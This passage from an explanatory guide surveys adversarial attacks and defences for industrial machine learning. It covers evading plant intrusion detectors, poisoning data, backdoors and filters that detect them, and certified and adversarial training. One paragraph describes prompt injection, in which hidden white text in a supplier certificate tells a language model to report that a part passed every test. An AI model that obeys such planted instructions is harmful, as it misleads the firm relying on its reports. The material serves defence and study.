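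A production line helps this attacker because the camera and lamp usually stay in the same place. But a sticker on a soother is itself an anomaly, so its pattern would have to hide the crack without raising the anomaly score. A worker might also peel the sticker off. The blue dot in the backdoor example is easier to use because the network has already learned to accept it from poisoned training data.

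### Hiding an attack from a plant's detector

In a plant, the attacker usually wants to hide a physical attack that is already under way. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), using recordings from the SWaT water-treatment plant. Their detector forecasts the next value of every signal and raises an alarm if its total error over ten readings is too large. The attacker falsifies the readings that the detector receives from some of the sensors, but not the others.

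The simplest method is to run a copy of the detector and send its forecast back as the next reading, which makes the error for that sensor zero. Other sensors may still show that something is wrong, so the attacker can then adjust the false readings until the errors on all the signals are small. In one attack meant to run a tank too low, four sensors had set off the alarm, but falsifying the readings from just one of them hid the attack.

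| Signals the detector monitors | Attacks it caught | Attacks then hidden | Average number of signals falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 flow and level sensors | 24 of 34 | 23 | 2.87 |
| 26 signals, including pumps and valves | 29 of 34 | 27 | 3.74 |

For comparison, the researchers tried a replay attack, which sends old recordings of normal operation. It had to falsify an average of 10.26 of the 26 signals, and it failed to hide six attacks. An old recording of the water level is unlikely to match what the pumps are currently doing.

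The attacker in these tests knows the detector and can predict how the plant will behave, apart from random sensor noise. Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector with the same design and data and tried the same false readings on it. The readings still hid 18 of the 23 attacks in the first row and 15 of the 27 in the second.

An attacker's success depends heavily on where the false readings enter. The attacker in Zizzo and colleagues' study can deceive the detector without affecting the controller. They cite an earlier study in which both received the same false data, as in Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning experiments. That study found no effective evasion attack, even with full knowledge of the detector, because the readings had to cause physical damage and look normal at the same time.

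Erba and colleagues attacked an autoencoder-based detector on data from two water distribution systems, the simulated BATADAL network and the real WADI testbed. Their white-box attacker finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error and tries other values for it, repeating this until the alarm stops. Their black-box attacker never queries the detector. It records normal traffic and trains a separate network to turn suspicious readings into plausible ones, which takes the trained network about five milliseconds or less per set of readings.

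The table gives recall, the share of attack readings that the detector catches, when the attacker can falsify every signal.

| Method | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| White-box search | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Black-box network | 0.14 | 0.31 |

Replay, which requires no machine learning, did at least as well as the other methods, except when the attacker controlled only part of the plant. When the attacker controlled only the sensors connected to one WADI controller, the white-box search cut recall to 0.12 and the black-box network cut it to 0.36, while replay left it at 0.64.

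Erba and colleagues conclude that replay works badly unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the signals, but their results are less clear-cut. With one BATADAL controller, replay reduced recall to 0.36, almost as low as the 0.34 the other two methods achieved. Which sensors the attacker controls seems to matter as much as how many.

They also ran the detector on the real WADI plant and repeated five physical manipulations. It caught four of the five when they were not concealed, but none when they were. The trial shows that the calculations are fast enough for a live plant. It does not show that falsifying a few sensors would be sufficient there, because the attacker could falsify every signal.

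### Changing only the timing

An intruder can also try to evade a detector that watches network traffic, without falsifying any sensor readings. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, exploit the way such detectors divide traffic into time windows. Suppose each window lasts two seconds and one of the attacker's packets would arrive after 1.9 seconds. Delaying it by 0.15 seconds moves it into the next window, which changes the packet counts and average gaps between packets that the detector calculates for both windows.

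The attacker needs to control only the timing of the malicious traffic, for instance from a compromised device on the network. The attack uses no queries and no substitute model. It never shifts a packet by more than the normal variation in the gaps between packets.

Ennaji and colleagues tested the method on 14 categories of attack from two industrial datasets, with shifts of up to one second, and the results varied widely. In one dataset's recordings of distributed denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a machine from many sources, the method hid 96% of the windows that a neural network had previously caught and about 85% of those caught by two tree-based detectors. In the other dataset's recordings of these attacks, it hid almost none.

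The high figures come from slow attacks that send few packets, where moving one packet can empty a whole window and leave the detector nothing to classify. Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of their success. But the packet still arrives in a neighbouring window, where the detector may catch it, so an attacker who hides 96% of the windows may hide a smaller share of the attacks.

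### Are there easier ways to do the damage?

An attacker who uses an adversarial example still has to cause the physical harm, such as overflowing a tank, separately. Someone who can falsify readings and operate valves could do that without fooling a machine-learning model. Even an attacker who wants to stay hidden may not need a sophisticated method. Erba and colleagues mention Stuxnet, the malware that slowed down nuclear centrifuges while sending false sensor readings to avoid detection. Their own replay results also suggest that a simple method may be enough.

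This objection is largely right about attackers who control most of a plant. It is weaker for an intruder who has taken over one pumping station, kilometres from the rest of the system, and needs several undisturbed hours to cause damage. Having to falsify ten signals instead of four could make the attack impossible for that intruder.

Even then, the best defence may be ordinary authentication. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent attacks on the readings as they travel through the network, though it would also hamper normal operation. A plant that can't authenticate every sensor could start with a few whose readings physically limit what the others can plausibly show, such as the flow meters on either side of a tank.

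### When the input comes from outside

The objection is much weaker when anyone can supply the input and the input itself is harmful. For example, a firm's malware scanner has to examine files from strangers. The attacker can't replace the malicious file with a harmless one, because the file has to do its damage after it gets through. Evasion is therefore the obvious approach, and the main difficulty is altering the file without breaking it.

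Chip manufacturing has a similar case. A hotspot is a part of a chip's layout that is likely to print badly, and some firms might use a neural network to find hotspots before production. *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (2019) reports a high success rate in altering layouts so that such a network missed their hotspots. A dishonest design contractor who wanted a hotspot to reach production couldn't submit a harmless layout instead, because the factory will make whatever the file contains.

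A dishonest supplier who provides the photographs often doesn't need an adversarial attack. If the soother factory accepts cherries based on the supplier's own photographs, the supplier could run PGD on pictures of cracked cherries, but it would be easier to send pictures of good ones. The factory should take its own photographs, which prevents both tricks.

A fraudster has only partial control over the input to a model that screens invoices for fraud. They can choose the wording, the date and perhaps the size of each invoice, but the invoice has to ask for money. On public roads, a logistics firm's automated lorry has to respond to whatever its camera records, and anyone can put a sticker on a street sign. The firm can't authenticate street signs, so it needs a model that is robust to altered ones, or a second source of information such as a map.

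Language models that read outside documents face a related attack called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text. A supplier might add a line in white type to a certificate, telling the model to report that the part has passed every test. As in evasion, the attacker changes only the input and needs no access to the training data. The instructions can be in plain English, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a gradient or keep pixel changes small. They may work because the model receives the firm's instructions and the supplier's text as one sequence, with no reliable barrier between them. As with planted documents in a document store, the model's weights don't change, so this isn't poisoning unless the text later enters a fine-tuning set. Deleting the text stops the attack but doesn't reverse any orders the model has already placed or any settings it has changed.

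## Can poisoned data be found and removed before training?

Some poisoned data can be found and removed before training. Filters catch many known kinds of poison, sometimes almost perfectly, but an attacker who knows how a filter works can often get past it. Filtering also removes good data, and the records that look most suspicious may describe the rare faults that are most important for an industrial model to learn.

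Every data sanitisation method relies on poisoned data differing from clean data in some way, since otherwise the poison wouldn't change what the model learns. Methods vary in where they check for that difference.

### Checking the records

The simplest method is to remove outliers. Suppose the soother factory describes each photograph with a few numbers, such as its brightness and the size of its largest dark mark. It calculates the average for each label and discards the 5% of photographs furthest from it. A cracked cherry labelled "good" has a larger dark mark than most good cherries, so its photograph should be among those discarded. This method assumes that honest records with the same label resemble each other, and that there is too little poison to move the average much.

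Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this filter and four others in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. One of the four measures distance only along the line between the two classes' averages. Another trains a model on all the data and discards the records that the model fits worst. None of the existing poisoning attacks the researchers tried got past the filters.

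Outlier removal works best on simple data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, warn that comparing raw images or text may not meaningfully measure their similarity. Moving a cherry slightly to the left in a photo changes thousands of pixels, although it's still the same cherry.

Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the SpamBayes filter, also proposed a defence called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). The defender trains a model on a small trusted set and measures its accuracy on held-out examples, then adds one new record, retrains, and rejects the record if accuracy drops noticeably. RONI should work well against attacks like the dictionary emails, where a single message affects tens of thousands of words.

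Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) retrains the model to test each record. If training takes one minute, checking a million records takes nearly two years. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes this as infeasible for deep networks and adds that such checks miss backdoors because the defender has no held-out examples containing the trigger.

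A nearest-neighbour check compares each record's label with the labels of the most similar records. If a photograph is labelled "good" but four of the five photographs most similar to it are labelled "defective", its label is probably wrong. The defender can then remove the photograph or relabel it "defective". This method relies on most of the neighbours being labelled correctly.

The same check can work on a network's features instead of pixels, which helps against clean-label poisoning. A feature-collision photograph labelled "good" will tend to have cracked cherries labelled "defective" as its neighbours, so its label stands out. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence of this kind against feature collision and a related attack.

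### Looking inside a trained network

Two well-known methods for finding backdoors begin by training a network on the suspect data. They then examine the network's features, remove any data that looks poisoned, and train again.

Activation clustering, a method from Chen and colleagues, relies on the network using different features to reach the same answer. A network that has learned the blue-dot rule accepts an ordinary photograph of a good cherry because the cherry has no cracks, but accepts a poisoned photograph because it has a blue dot. This difference should appear in the activations, the numbers that the network's last hidden layer produces for each photograph.

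The method takes all the photographs with one label, compresses each one's activations to about ten numbers, and sorts the photographs into two groups by how similar those numbers are. It always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether either one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas in a poisoned class the smaller group usually contained almost exactly the poisoned examples. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect group and have it classify that group. If the new network classifies most of the photographs labelled "good" as defective, they are probably poisoned.

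On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering did equally well on road signs and film reviews, but in every test the poison made up roughly a tenth of the affected class or more. If 250 poisoned photographs were hidden among half a million good ones, the two clusters it finds might reflect a more common difference, such as a change in lighting, rather than the poison.

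Chen and colleagues also proposed a quicker test, the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the two groups separate. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many clean sets of pictures scored higher than sets containing triggers. These triggers had been found in normally trained networks, not planted by poisoning, but a factory using this score could still waste a lot of time checking clean data.

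Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which a class's features vary most. If a class contains a small group of poisoned pictures whose features differ strongly from the rest, that direction tends to point towards them. Each picture x gets the score

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is the picture's features, R̄ is the class average and v is the direction of greatest variation. The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned pictures there could be, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring pictures from each class, and retrains.

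"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" tested a method for removing poisoned data by adding 250 mislabelled pictures to a class of 5,000 in CIFAR-10. In most runs, the method removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case it left 57, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. That backdoor was weak to begin with, since the paper normally counts one as established only at a success rate of about 90%.

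As written, the procedure removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, so it discards at least 3,500 clean pictures to catch 250 poisoned ones. CIFAR-10 is large enough that accuracy on ordinary pictures still stayed between 92% and 93%.

Tran, Li and Mądry also prove that the method works if the average features of the clean and poisoned pictures in a class are far enough apart. The squared distance between the two averages must be at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ is the largest standard deviation of the features in any direction, for clean or poisoned pictures. This guarantee is harder to obtain when poison is scarce. The averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 35 if 0.5% is. The method can still succeed when the averages are closer than this.

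### What a 95% filter leaves behind

Suppose a firm has one million records, of which 250 are poisoned. Its filter catches 95% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 238 | 12 |
| Clean records | 9,998 | 989,752 |

The firm discards about 10,000 clean records and keeps about 12 poisoned ones. Only one in 43 flagged records is poisoned, because clean records far outnumber poisoned ones and some are flagged by mistake.

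Whether this is good enough depends on the attack. Twelve poisoned records left among nearly a million would hardly affect a model's overall accuracy, so the filter would stop most availability attacks. It would probably also stop a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted, which failed even with 100 poisoned documents. But it would not stop an attack like that of Shafahi and colleagues, who needed only one poisoned picture to cause a chosen error when the victim retrained just the last layer of a network.

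Losing 1% of the clean data would matter little if the loss were spread evenly, but a filter that looks for unusual records removes rare clean records more often than common ones. Suppose the million records include 500 of a rare bearing fault, and the filter removes 200 of them because they look unusual. The filter has still removed only 1% of the clean data overall, but the firm has lost 40% of its examples of the fault it bought the model to find.

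Nearest-neighbour relabelling can be worse than deletion. The soother factory might have only three photographs of a particular hairline crack, which otherwise look like good cherries. When the check compares one of them with its five nearest neighbours, at most two can show the same crack. If the other three are good cherries, the check changes the label from "defective" to "good", which creates the same kind of mislabelled example that an attacker would add.

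A firm can avoid much of this damage by having people review flagged records before deleting them. Reviewing 10,236 photographs at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours. That is practical when an inspector can recognise the error, as with cracked cherries labelled "good". Review helps much less with clean-label poisoning or sensor readings, where a person may see nothing wrong.

Developers of large language models can tolerate many more false alarms because they collect far more web text than they use. For instance, the ordinary text filters in Graf and colleagues' study blocked more than nine in ten of the planted comments that reached them. Code datasets are smaller and may need more targeted checks. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to models trained on code. Every attack configuration it tested succeeded 100% of the time,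 even with 1% of the data poisoned, and it warns that developers comparing models might prefer the poisoned one.

### Attackers who know about the filter

Koh and colleagues found that their five filters stopped the older attacks, then designed three new attacks to get past the filters. The attacker could add poisoned data equal to 3% of the training set, and each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class.

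The new attacks place poisoned examples close together, which makes them hard to catch with a filter that looks for isolated records. Filters that discard badly fitted records are also less effective, because a model tends to fit a group of similar examples better than a single odd one. Koh and colleagues prove that for some common two-class models, under certain conditions, an attack using only copies of two examples, one in each class, can be as effective as one using more varied examples.

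In these attacks, the attacker also searches for the most harmful example that the filter will accept, much as the attacker in the cooling water example sent readings of exactly c + r.

The strongest attack raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to at least 24%, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to at least 29%, whichever of the five methods the defender used to filter the training data.

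A filter's catch rate therefore depends on the attack as much as on the filter. The 95% in the example above might come from tests on attacks designed without knowledge of the filter. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test each poisoned record in advance and submit only those that pass. The catch rate then falls towards zero, while the firm still discards 10,000 good records. Tests on known attacks also overstate the catch rate because the filter was designed with those attacks in mind.

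Methods that examine a network's features have the same problem. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to get around one of them, activation clustering, without giving up a convenient trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) showed that an attacker could evade another, spectral signatures. Its poisoned training pictures have correct labels and don't visibly contain the trigger, but their features resemble those of pictures that do. The researchers helped the defence by specifying which class was poisoned, and let it flag 135 of the 800 pictures. For most pairs of classes it found none of the 100 poisoned pictures, and at best it found almost half.

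In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that poisoned and clean examples separate in a network's features across a wide range of existing attacks. They then designed attacks that reduce this separation by weakening the link between trigger and label during training and by varying the triggers. Defences that depend on the separation performed poorly against these attacks.

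### Why filters are still worth having

Filtering can still limit the damage. Koh and colleagues' attacks barely harmed a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, even with 3% poison. Without the filter that measures distance along the line between the class averages, 1% poison raised the error rate from 0.7% to 4%. Against the spam classifier, an older attack that they had only partly adapted to the defences produced an error rate of about 10%, less than half the rate from the best new attack.

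The attacker in these experiments also knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When the defender trained the model slightly differently than the attacker expected, the filter that discards records the model fits badly greatly reduced the damage. A real attacker who has to guess would therefore need to be more cautious. Cinà and colleagues point out that less conspicuous poison also has less effect on the model.

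An attacker who can't evade the filter could still try submitting more poisoned records. To get 250 past a filter that catches 95%, the attacker would have to submit 5,000. A dishonest labeller would find it harder to arrange that many, and an inspector who checks a random sample would be more likely to notice them.

Koh and colleagues' results come from linear models and availability attacks, so they don't show how much a filter would hinder someone planting a backdoor in a deep network. But a filter that is easy to run and forces an attacker to learn about the factory's training process is usually worth using, provided it doesn't delete examples of rare faults.

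### Scanning the finished model

A firm that downloads a finished model has no training data to filter, but it can look for a backdoor in the model itself. Neural Cleanse, the best-known scanner for this, searches for the smallest change to a small set of clean pictures that would make the model give them all the same label, and repeats the search for each label. Normally many pixels have to change before the model changes its answer. If changing a few pixels in one corner is enough for one label, those pixels may be the backdoor's trigger.

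The scanner needs access to the model's weights. It also works by comparing labels, so if a network only distinguishes good from defective, it's hard to say which change is suspiciously small. Even a small trigger doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model, because researchers have found triggers in normally trained networks.

Goldblum and colleagues describe several alternatives. DeepInspect doesn't need clean pictures because it reconstructs substitutes from the model. MNTD trains many clean and backdoored networks, then trains another model to distinguish them by their outputs on a chosen set of inputs. It appears to work even on network designs that weren't used in its training. STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use by blending each one with other pictures. If the model gives the same answer for nearly every blend, something in the original picture is probably determining the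 answer regardless of what it is blended with.

Attackers can adapt to scanners too. According to Cinà and colleagues, adding correctly labelled pictures that contain the trigger makes it harder for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the trigger. They note that researchers have tested few poisoning defences against attackers who know about them, so it is unclear how well most would work against such attackers.

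### Checking where the data came from

Provenance controls check who produced a record and whether anyone has changed it since, rather than whether its contents look poisoned. They therefore work equally well against subtle and obvious poison, and they don't discard records of rare faults for looking unusual.

A digital signature is one such control. The thermometer, or a small computer attached to it, uses a secret key to calculate a code from each reading and its time. The historian stores the code with the reading, and the firm checks that the two match before training. An intruder who edits old records can't produce matching codes without the key. A hash can similarly reveal changes to a file, such as a batch of photographs, if the firm stores the original hash where the intruder can't replace it.

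Signatures don't help if the data is already false when it is signed. Someone who holds an ice pack against the thermometer or tampers with its calibration gets a valid signature on a false reading, and a labelling contractor with a proper login can sign false labels. In the cooling water example, signatures still take away the attacker's least noticeable option, which is editing the archive. The attacker has to falsify live readings instead, which operators might notice.

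Redundant sensors can reveal when one of them gives a false reading. If three thermometers read 50, 50 and 60 °C, their average is 53.3, but the middle value is still 50. An attacker has to corrupt two of the three to move the middle value. Kravchik and colleagues warned that this protection largely disappears if all three came from the same supplier or sit in the same unlocked cabinet. A flow or power reading that limits which temperatures are physically possible may be a better check than a third identical thermometer.

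Cinà and colleagues recommend letting only trusted users change training data, recording who changed what, and randomising when and where the firm collects data, so that an attacker can't easily predict which records the firm will use. Logs can also make RONI practical, because a factory with 20 labelling contractors can leave out one contractor's work at a time and see whether accuracy improves, which takes 20 retrainings instead of a million. This test still wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

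A record's arrival time is also useful. Koh and colleagues describe a 2008 method by Cretu and colleagues which assumes that, over a long enough period, an attack will affect only short stretches of the data. This assumption is reasonable for a brief intrusion, but it would fail against a saboteur who adds a few false readings every day for a year.

A firm can compare new data with a trusted reference set, such as a few thousand photographs that two inspectors have checked. Koh and colleagues leave open whether a small set is enough to stop attackers without rejecting legitimate records that don't resemble it. A firm with a large trusted set could train on that set alone. The set has to include the rare faults, and the firm has to update it as the process drifts. Clean-label poison could also get past the inspectors who compile it.

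### Repairing a poisoned model

If the firm knows which records are poisoned, it can delete them and retrain the model from scratch. A log of where each record came from helps, because the firm can then remove everything from the same account or sensor, including records that no filter flagged.

Without such a log, influence functions can help trace the poison. They estimate how the model's errors would change if a given training example were missing. Goldblum and colleagues report that these estimates are good at picking out mislabelled examples for a person to inspect. For a backdoor, the firm would first need an input that triggers it, because the method can't trace a backdoor from ordinary test errors.

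Retraining from scratch isn't always necessary. Chen and colleagues took a digit classifier with 33% of its training data poisoned, corrected the labels on the poisoned pictures and continued training on those pictures alone. Error rates on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures fell from 31–35% to under 2%. This took 14 passes through the corrected pictures, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset for full retraining.

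A firm that has reconstructed the trigger but doesn't have the poisoned data can instead add the trigger to clean pictures, keep their correct labels, and train the model to ignore it. If the scanner has recovered only part of the trigger, part of the backdoor may survive.

A defender can prune a network without knowing the trigger. The defender runs clean pictures through the network and removes the neurons that stay inactive, in the hope that only the backdoor uses them. Chen and colleagues object that this lowers accuracy. In a factory, some of those neurons might be needed to detect a fault that didn't appear in the clean pictures, so the firm should test the pruned model on every rare fault it has on record.

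Goldblum and colleagues reported in a 2020 survey that further training of a whole image network on clean data virtually eliminates basic backdoors. They also reported that even backdoors designed to survive later training did so only when the firm left most of the network's layers unchanged. Language models may be harder to repair this way, since further training on ordinary clean text weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor only slowly.

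## Can training make a model resistant to poisoned data and hostile inputs?

Training methods can limit the damage from both poisoned data and hostile inputs, but the protection is often narrow and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Engineers use the term "robust training" for two goals. One is to get a good model from data that may contain undiscovered poison, and the other is to get a model that still gives the right answers when someone tampers with its inputs. A method that achieves one goal may not help with the other.

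### Capping the influence of a record

The cooling water detector is easy to poison because it uses an average, which shifts more the further a false reading is from the truth. A median is harder to shift. Suppose the honest readings vary around 50 °C with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and an attacker who supplies a tenth of all readings always sends the highest value the detector accepts. The average ends up about 0.56 degrees too high, but the median ends up only about 0.14 degrees too high. Higher readings wouldn't move the median any further, because it depends on how many readings lie above it, not on how far above it they are.

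An attacker who supplies more than half the readings can set the median to any value, so the median doesn't protect a plant with one thermometer. It also responds slowly to real changes. If a new pump suddenly lowers the temperature by 2 degrees, the median hardly moves until about half the stored readings come from after the change.

A trimmed loss applies a similar idea to a neural network. In each round, the training algorithm calculates the loss on every record, ignores the records with the highest losses (say, the top 5%), and adjusts the weights to fit the rest. If the network has mostly learned from correctly labelled photographs, a cracked cherry labelled "good" will fit badly, so the algorithm skips it. This resembles the filter that discards badly fitted records before training, except that the algorithm chooses again in every round and can bring back a record it wrongly dropped.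 It shares that filter's problems with clusters of similar poisoned records and with rare faults.

Differentially private training doesn't try to decide which records to trust. Researchers developed it to stop models from revealing personal data, but it also limits what a poisoner can do. The algorithm shrinks every record's gradient to at most a fixed length, adds the gradients together and then adds random noise. This limits how much any record can change the probability of a given outcome. In the simplest version, if an attacker adds or removes k records,

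probability with poison ≤ e^(kq) × probability without poison

where q is the privacy parameter. Suppose training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a network that passes a particular cracked cherry. With q = 0.5, four poisoned records can raise that chance to at most 7.4%. With ten, the formula gives 148%, which guarantees nothing. A smaller q would extend the guarantee to more records but require more noise, which makes the network less accurate. The noise also obscures what the network could have learned from the factory's only three photographs of a hairline crack.

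### When several sites train one model

In federated learning, the coordinator can't inspect each site's data, so it has to limit each site's influence. Suppose nine honest sites send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 for one weight, and a hostile site sends −20. The plain average is −1.1, which moves the weight in the wrong direction.

A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Here it gives 0.975, close to the honest average of 1.0. The result would be the same whether the hostile site sent −2,000 or 0.8.

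Another rule, Krum, uses only one site's update in each round. For each update, the coordinator adds up the squared distances to the most similar updates from other sites, then picks the update with the smallest total. With ten sites, of which at most two are hostile, each total covers the six most similar updates, and the nine updates not picked are discarded.

Both rules assume that honest sites resemble each other. If one plant has an unusual moulding machine, Krum will seldom choose its update, and the trimmed mean will drop the plant's values for the weights where they differ most from the other sites' values. The plant may therefore get a shared model that has learned little about its machine. Neither rule stops a hostile site from sending changes of ordinary size in every round.

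### A vote that poison can't overturn

A certified defence has a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) base such a proof on a vote. They split the training data into slices, train a separate model on each, and use the answer that gets the most votes. They assign each record to a slice using a number calculated from the record's contents, so adding a poisoned record affects only one slice.

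Suppose the soother factory trains 50 models, and 34 of them call a cherry defective while 16 call it good. At worst, poisoning a slice switches one vote from "defective" to "good", which reduces the lead of 18 by two. After eight switches the vote is 26 to 24, and the factory still rejects the cherry. After nine it is 25 to 25. An attack that affects fewer than nine slices therefore can't reverse the result, however clever the poison is. In general, the number of affected slices that the vote can tolerate is

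⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it wouldn't, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Altering an existing record counts as two changes because it removes the old version from one slice and may put the new version in another. A limit of eight changes therefore covers eight added records but only four altered ones.

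Levine and Feizi tested the method on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, along with a variant for attackers who can change only labels. In that variant, the models share features learned from all the pictures without labels, and each model uses only its own slice of the labels. The table shows how many changes the vote could withstand and still be provably correct on at least half the test pictures.

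| Slices | Accuracy, any change | Changes tolerated | Accuracy, labels only | Label changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.52% | None | 89.02% | 392 |

With 50 slices, certified accuracy against nine changes is about 50%, compared with 70.16% on unpoisoned data. Ordinary networks can get about 95% on these pictures, but part of the gap is due to the simpler network Levine and Feizi used. Nine changes are only 0.018% of the training set. The label-only results are much more useful for a factory that takes its own photographs and pays a contractor to label them, because tolerating 392 false labels in 50,000 comes close to covering a contractor who falsifies 1%.

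A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If the soother factory has only three photographs of a hairline crack, at most three of the 50 models will train on any of them. The models might then pass a cherry with that crack by 47 votes to 3, and the certificate would guarantee that 21 poisoned records couldn't change the result.

Slicing reduces accuracy even more on harder tasks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) reports results on 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 classes. A single network got 52.53% right, three slices got 35.92%, and sixteen got 18.29%. On an easier version of the task, where an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100 guesses, accuracy fell only from 97.03% to 83.17% with sixteen slices. Slicing may therefore reduce accuracy less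 than the 1,000-class results suggest when a model only has to tell good items from defective ones. A factory can estimate the loss with little computation by training one model on a fiftieth of its data.

The vote can also help beyond its certified limit. With sixteen slices, the proof covers at most eight changes, but Wang and Feizi planted backdoors using 1,281 poisoned pictures. When the trigger was a single black pixel, the attack succeeded 67.36% of the time against a single network and 0.35% against the vote. When the trigger was a 16-by-16 square, it succeeded about 99% of the time against both. The roughly 80 poisoned pictures in each slice were apparently too few to teach a network to recognise one pixel but enough to teach it to recognise a large square. This fits the earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share, since splitting the data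 reduces the number each model sees.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later method, *Finite Aggregation*, which gets stronger certificates by using each record in several models. The voting itself may have little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is right, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as little data as possible. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

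Slicing by content works badly for sensor data because an attacker who controls a thermometer for a day can send thousands of false readings, which will end up in every slice. Wang and Feizi mention Temporal Aggregation, which trains each model on data from a different period. A plant with 50 weekly slices could confine a two-week intrusion to two or three of them. However, each model would be trained on only one week's weather and raw materials, so the plant would have to check that the models' combined vote still classifies normal operation correctly.

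### Training on attacked inputs

None of these methods is designed to stop an attacker from altering the picture that a finished network has to judge. The main defence against that is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answers:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ max L(θ; x + δ, y) over all δ with |δ| ≤ ε ]

As before, x is a picture, y its label, θ the weights, L the loss, and δ a change of at most ε to each pixel. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change that most increases the loss. The outer minimum represents the defender, who adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed pictures. In practice, the training algorithm runs a few steps of PGD on each batch, then trains on the changed pictures with their correct labels.

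Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step needs about as much calculation as a weight update. A run that used to take two hours takes most of a day. Using a single step only about doubles the computation, but it sometimes fails completely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a single-step method with ten-step PGD on a small network and pictures in 100 classes. At the smallest of four perturbation sizes, accuracy under attack was 22.68% with the single-step method and 23.78% with PGD. At the largest, it was 0.00% and 4.13%. A network can learn to resist the weak attack used in training without learning to resist a stronger one, so a team that trains with a single step should still test with a strong attack.

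RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows results from April 2026. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 10 classes | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Best robust network, 10 classes | 93.68% | 73.71% |
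| Small network, 100 million synthetic pictures | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| Small network, no extra pictures | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| Small network, fast training | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Best robust network, 100 classes | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The best robust network is only about one percentage point less accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary one, but this comparison makes adversarial training look better than it is. The robust network is far larger and learned from 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set. An attacker can still make it fail on more than a quarter of the pictures with changes within the limit of 8, which are barely visible to a person. The result dates from 2024, and nobody had beaten it on the leaderboard by April 2026.

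A fairer comparison is between robust and ordinary networks of the same design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) attempts this for nearly all of 186 robust models. Under the same pixel limit as in the table, robust models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures with 10 classes, and 17.47 points less accurate with 100. On ImageNet, with half that limit, the loss was 8.52 points. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With only exact matches, the losses are 7.92, 13.96 and 8.52 points. Bunzel suggests that a firm might accept a two-point loss as insurance against attacks, but that a ten-point loss could make the model unusable.

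### Noise and a certified radius

High accuracy against AutoAttack doesn't prove that a better attack would fail. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed into a certified defence in 2019, does provide a proof. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, the answer can't change as long as the attacker's change has a length of less than

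R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

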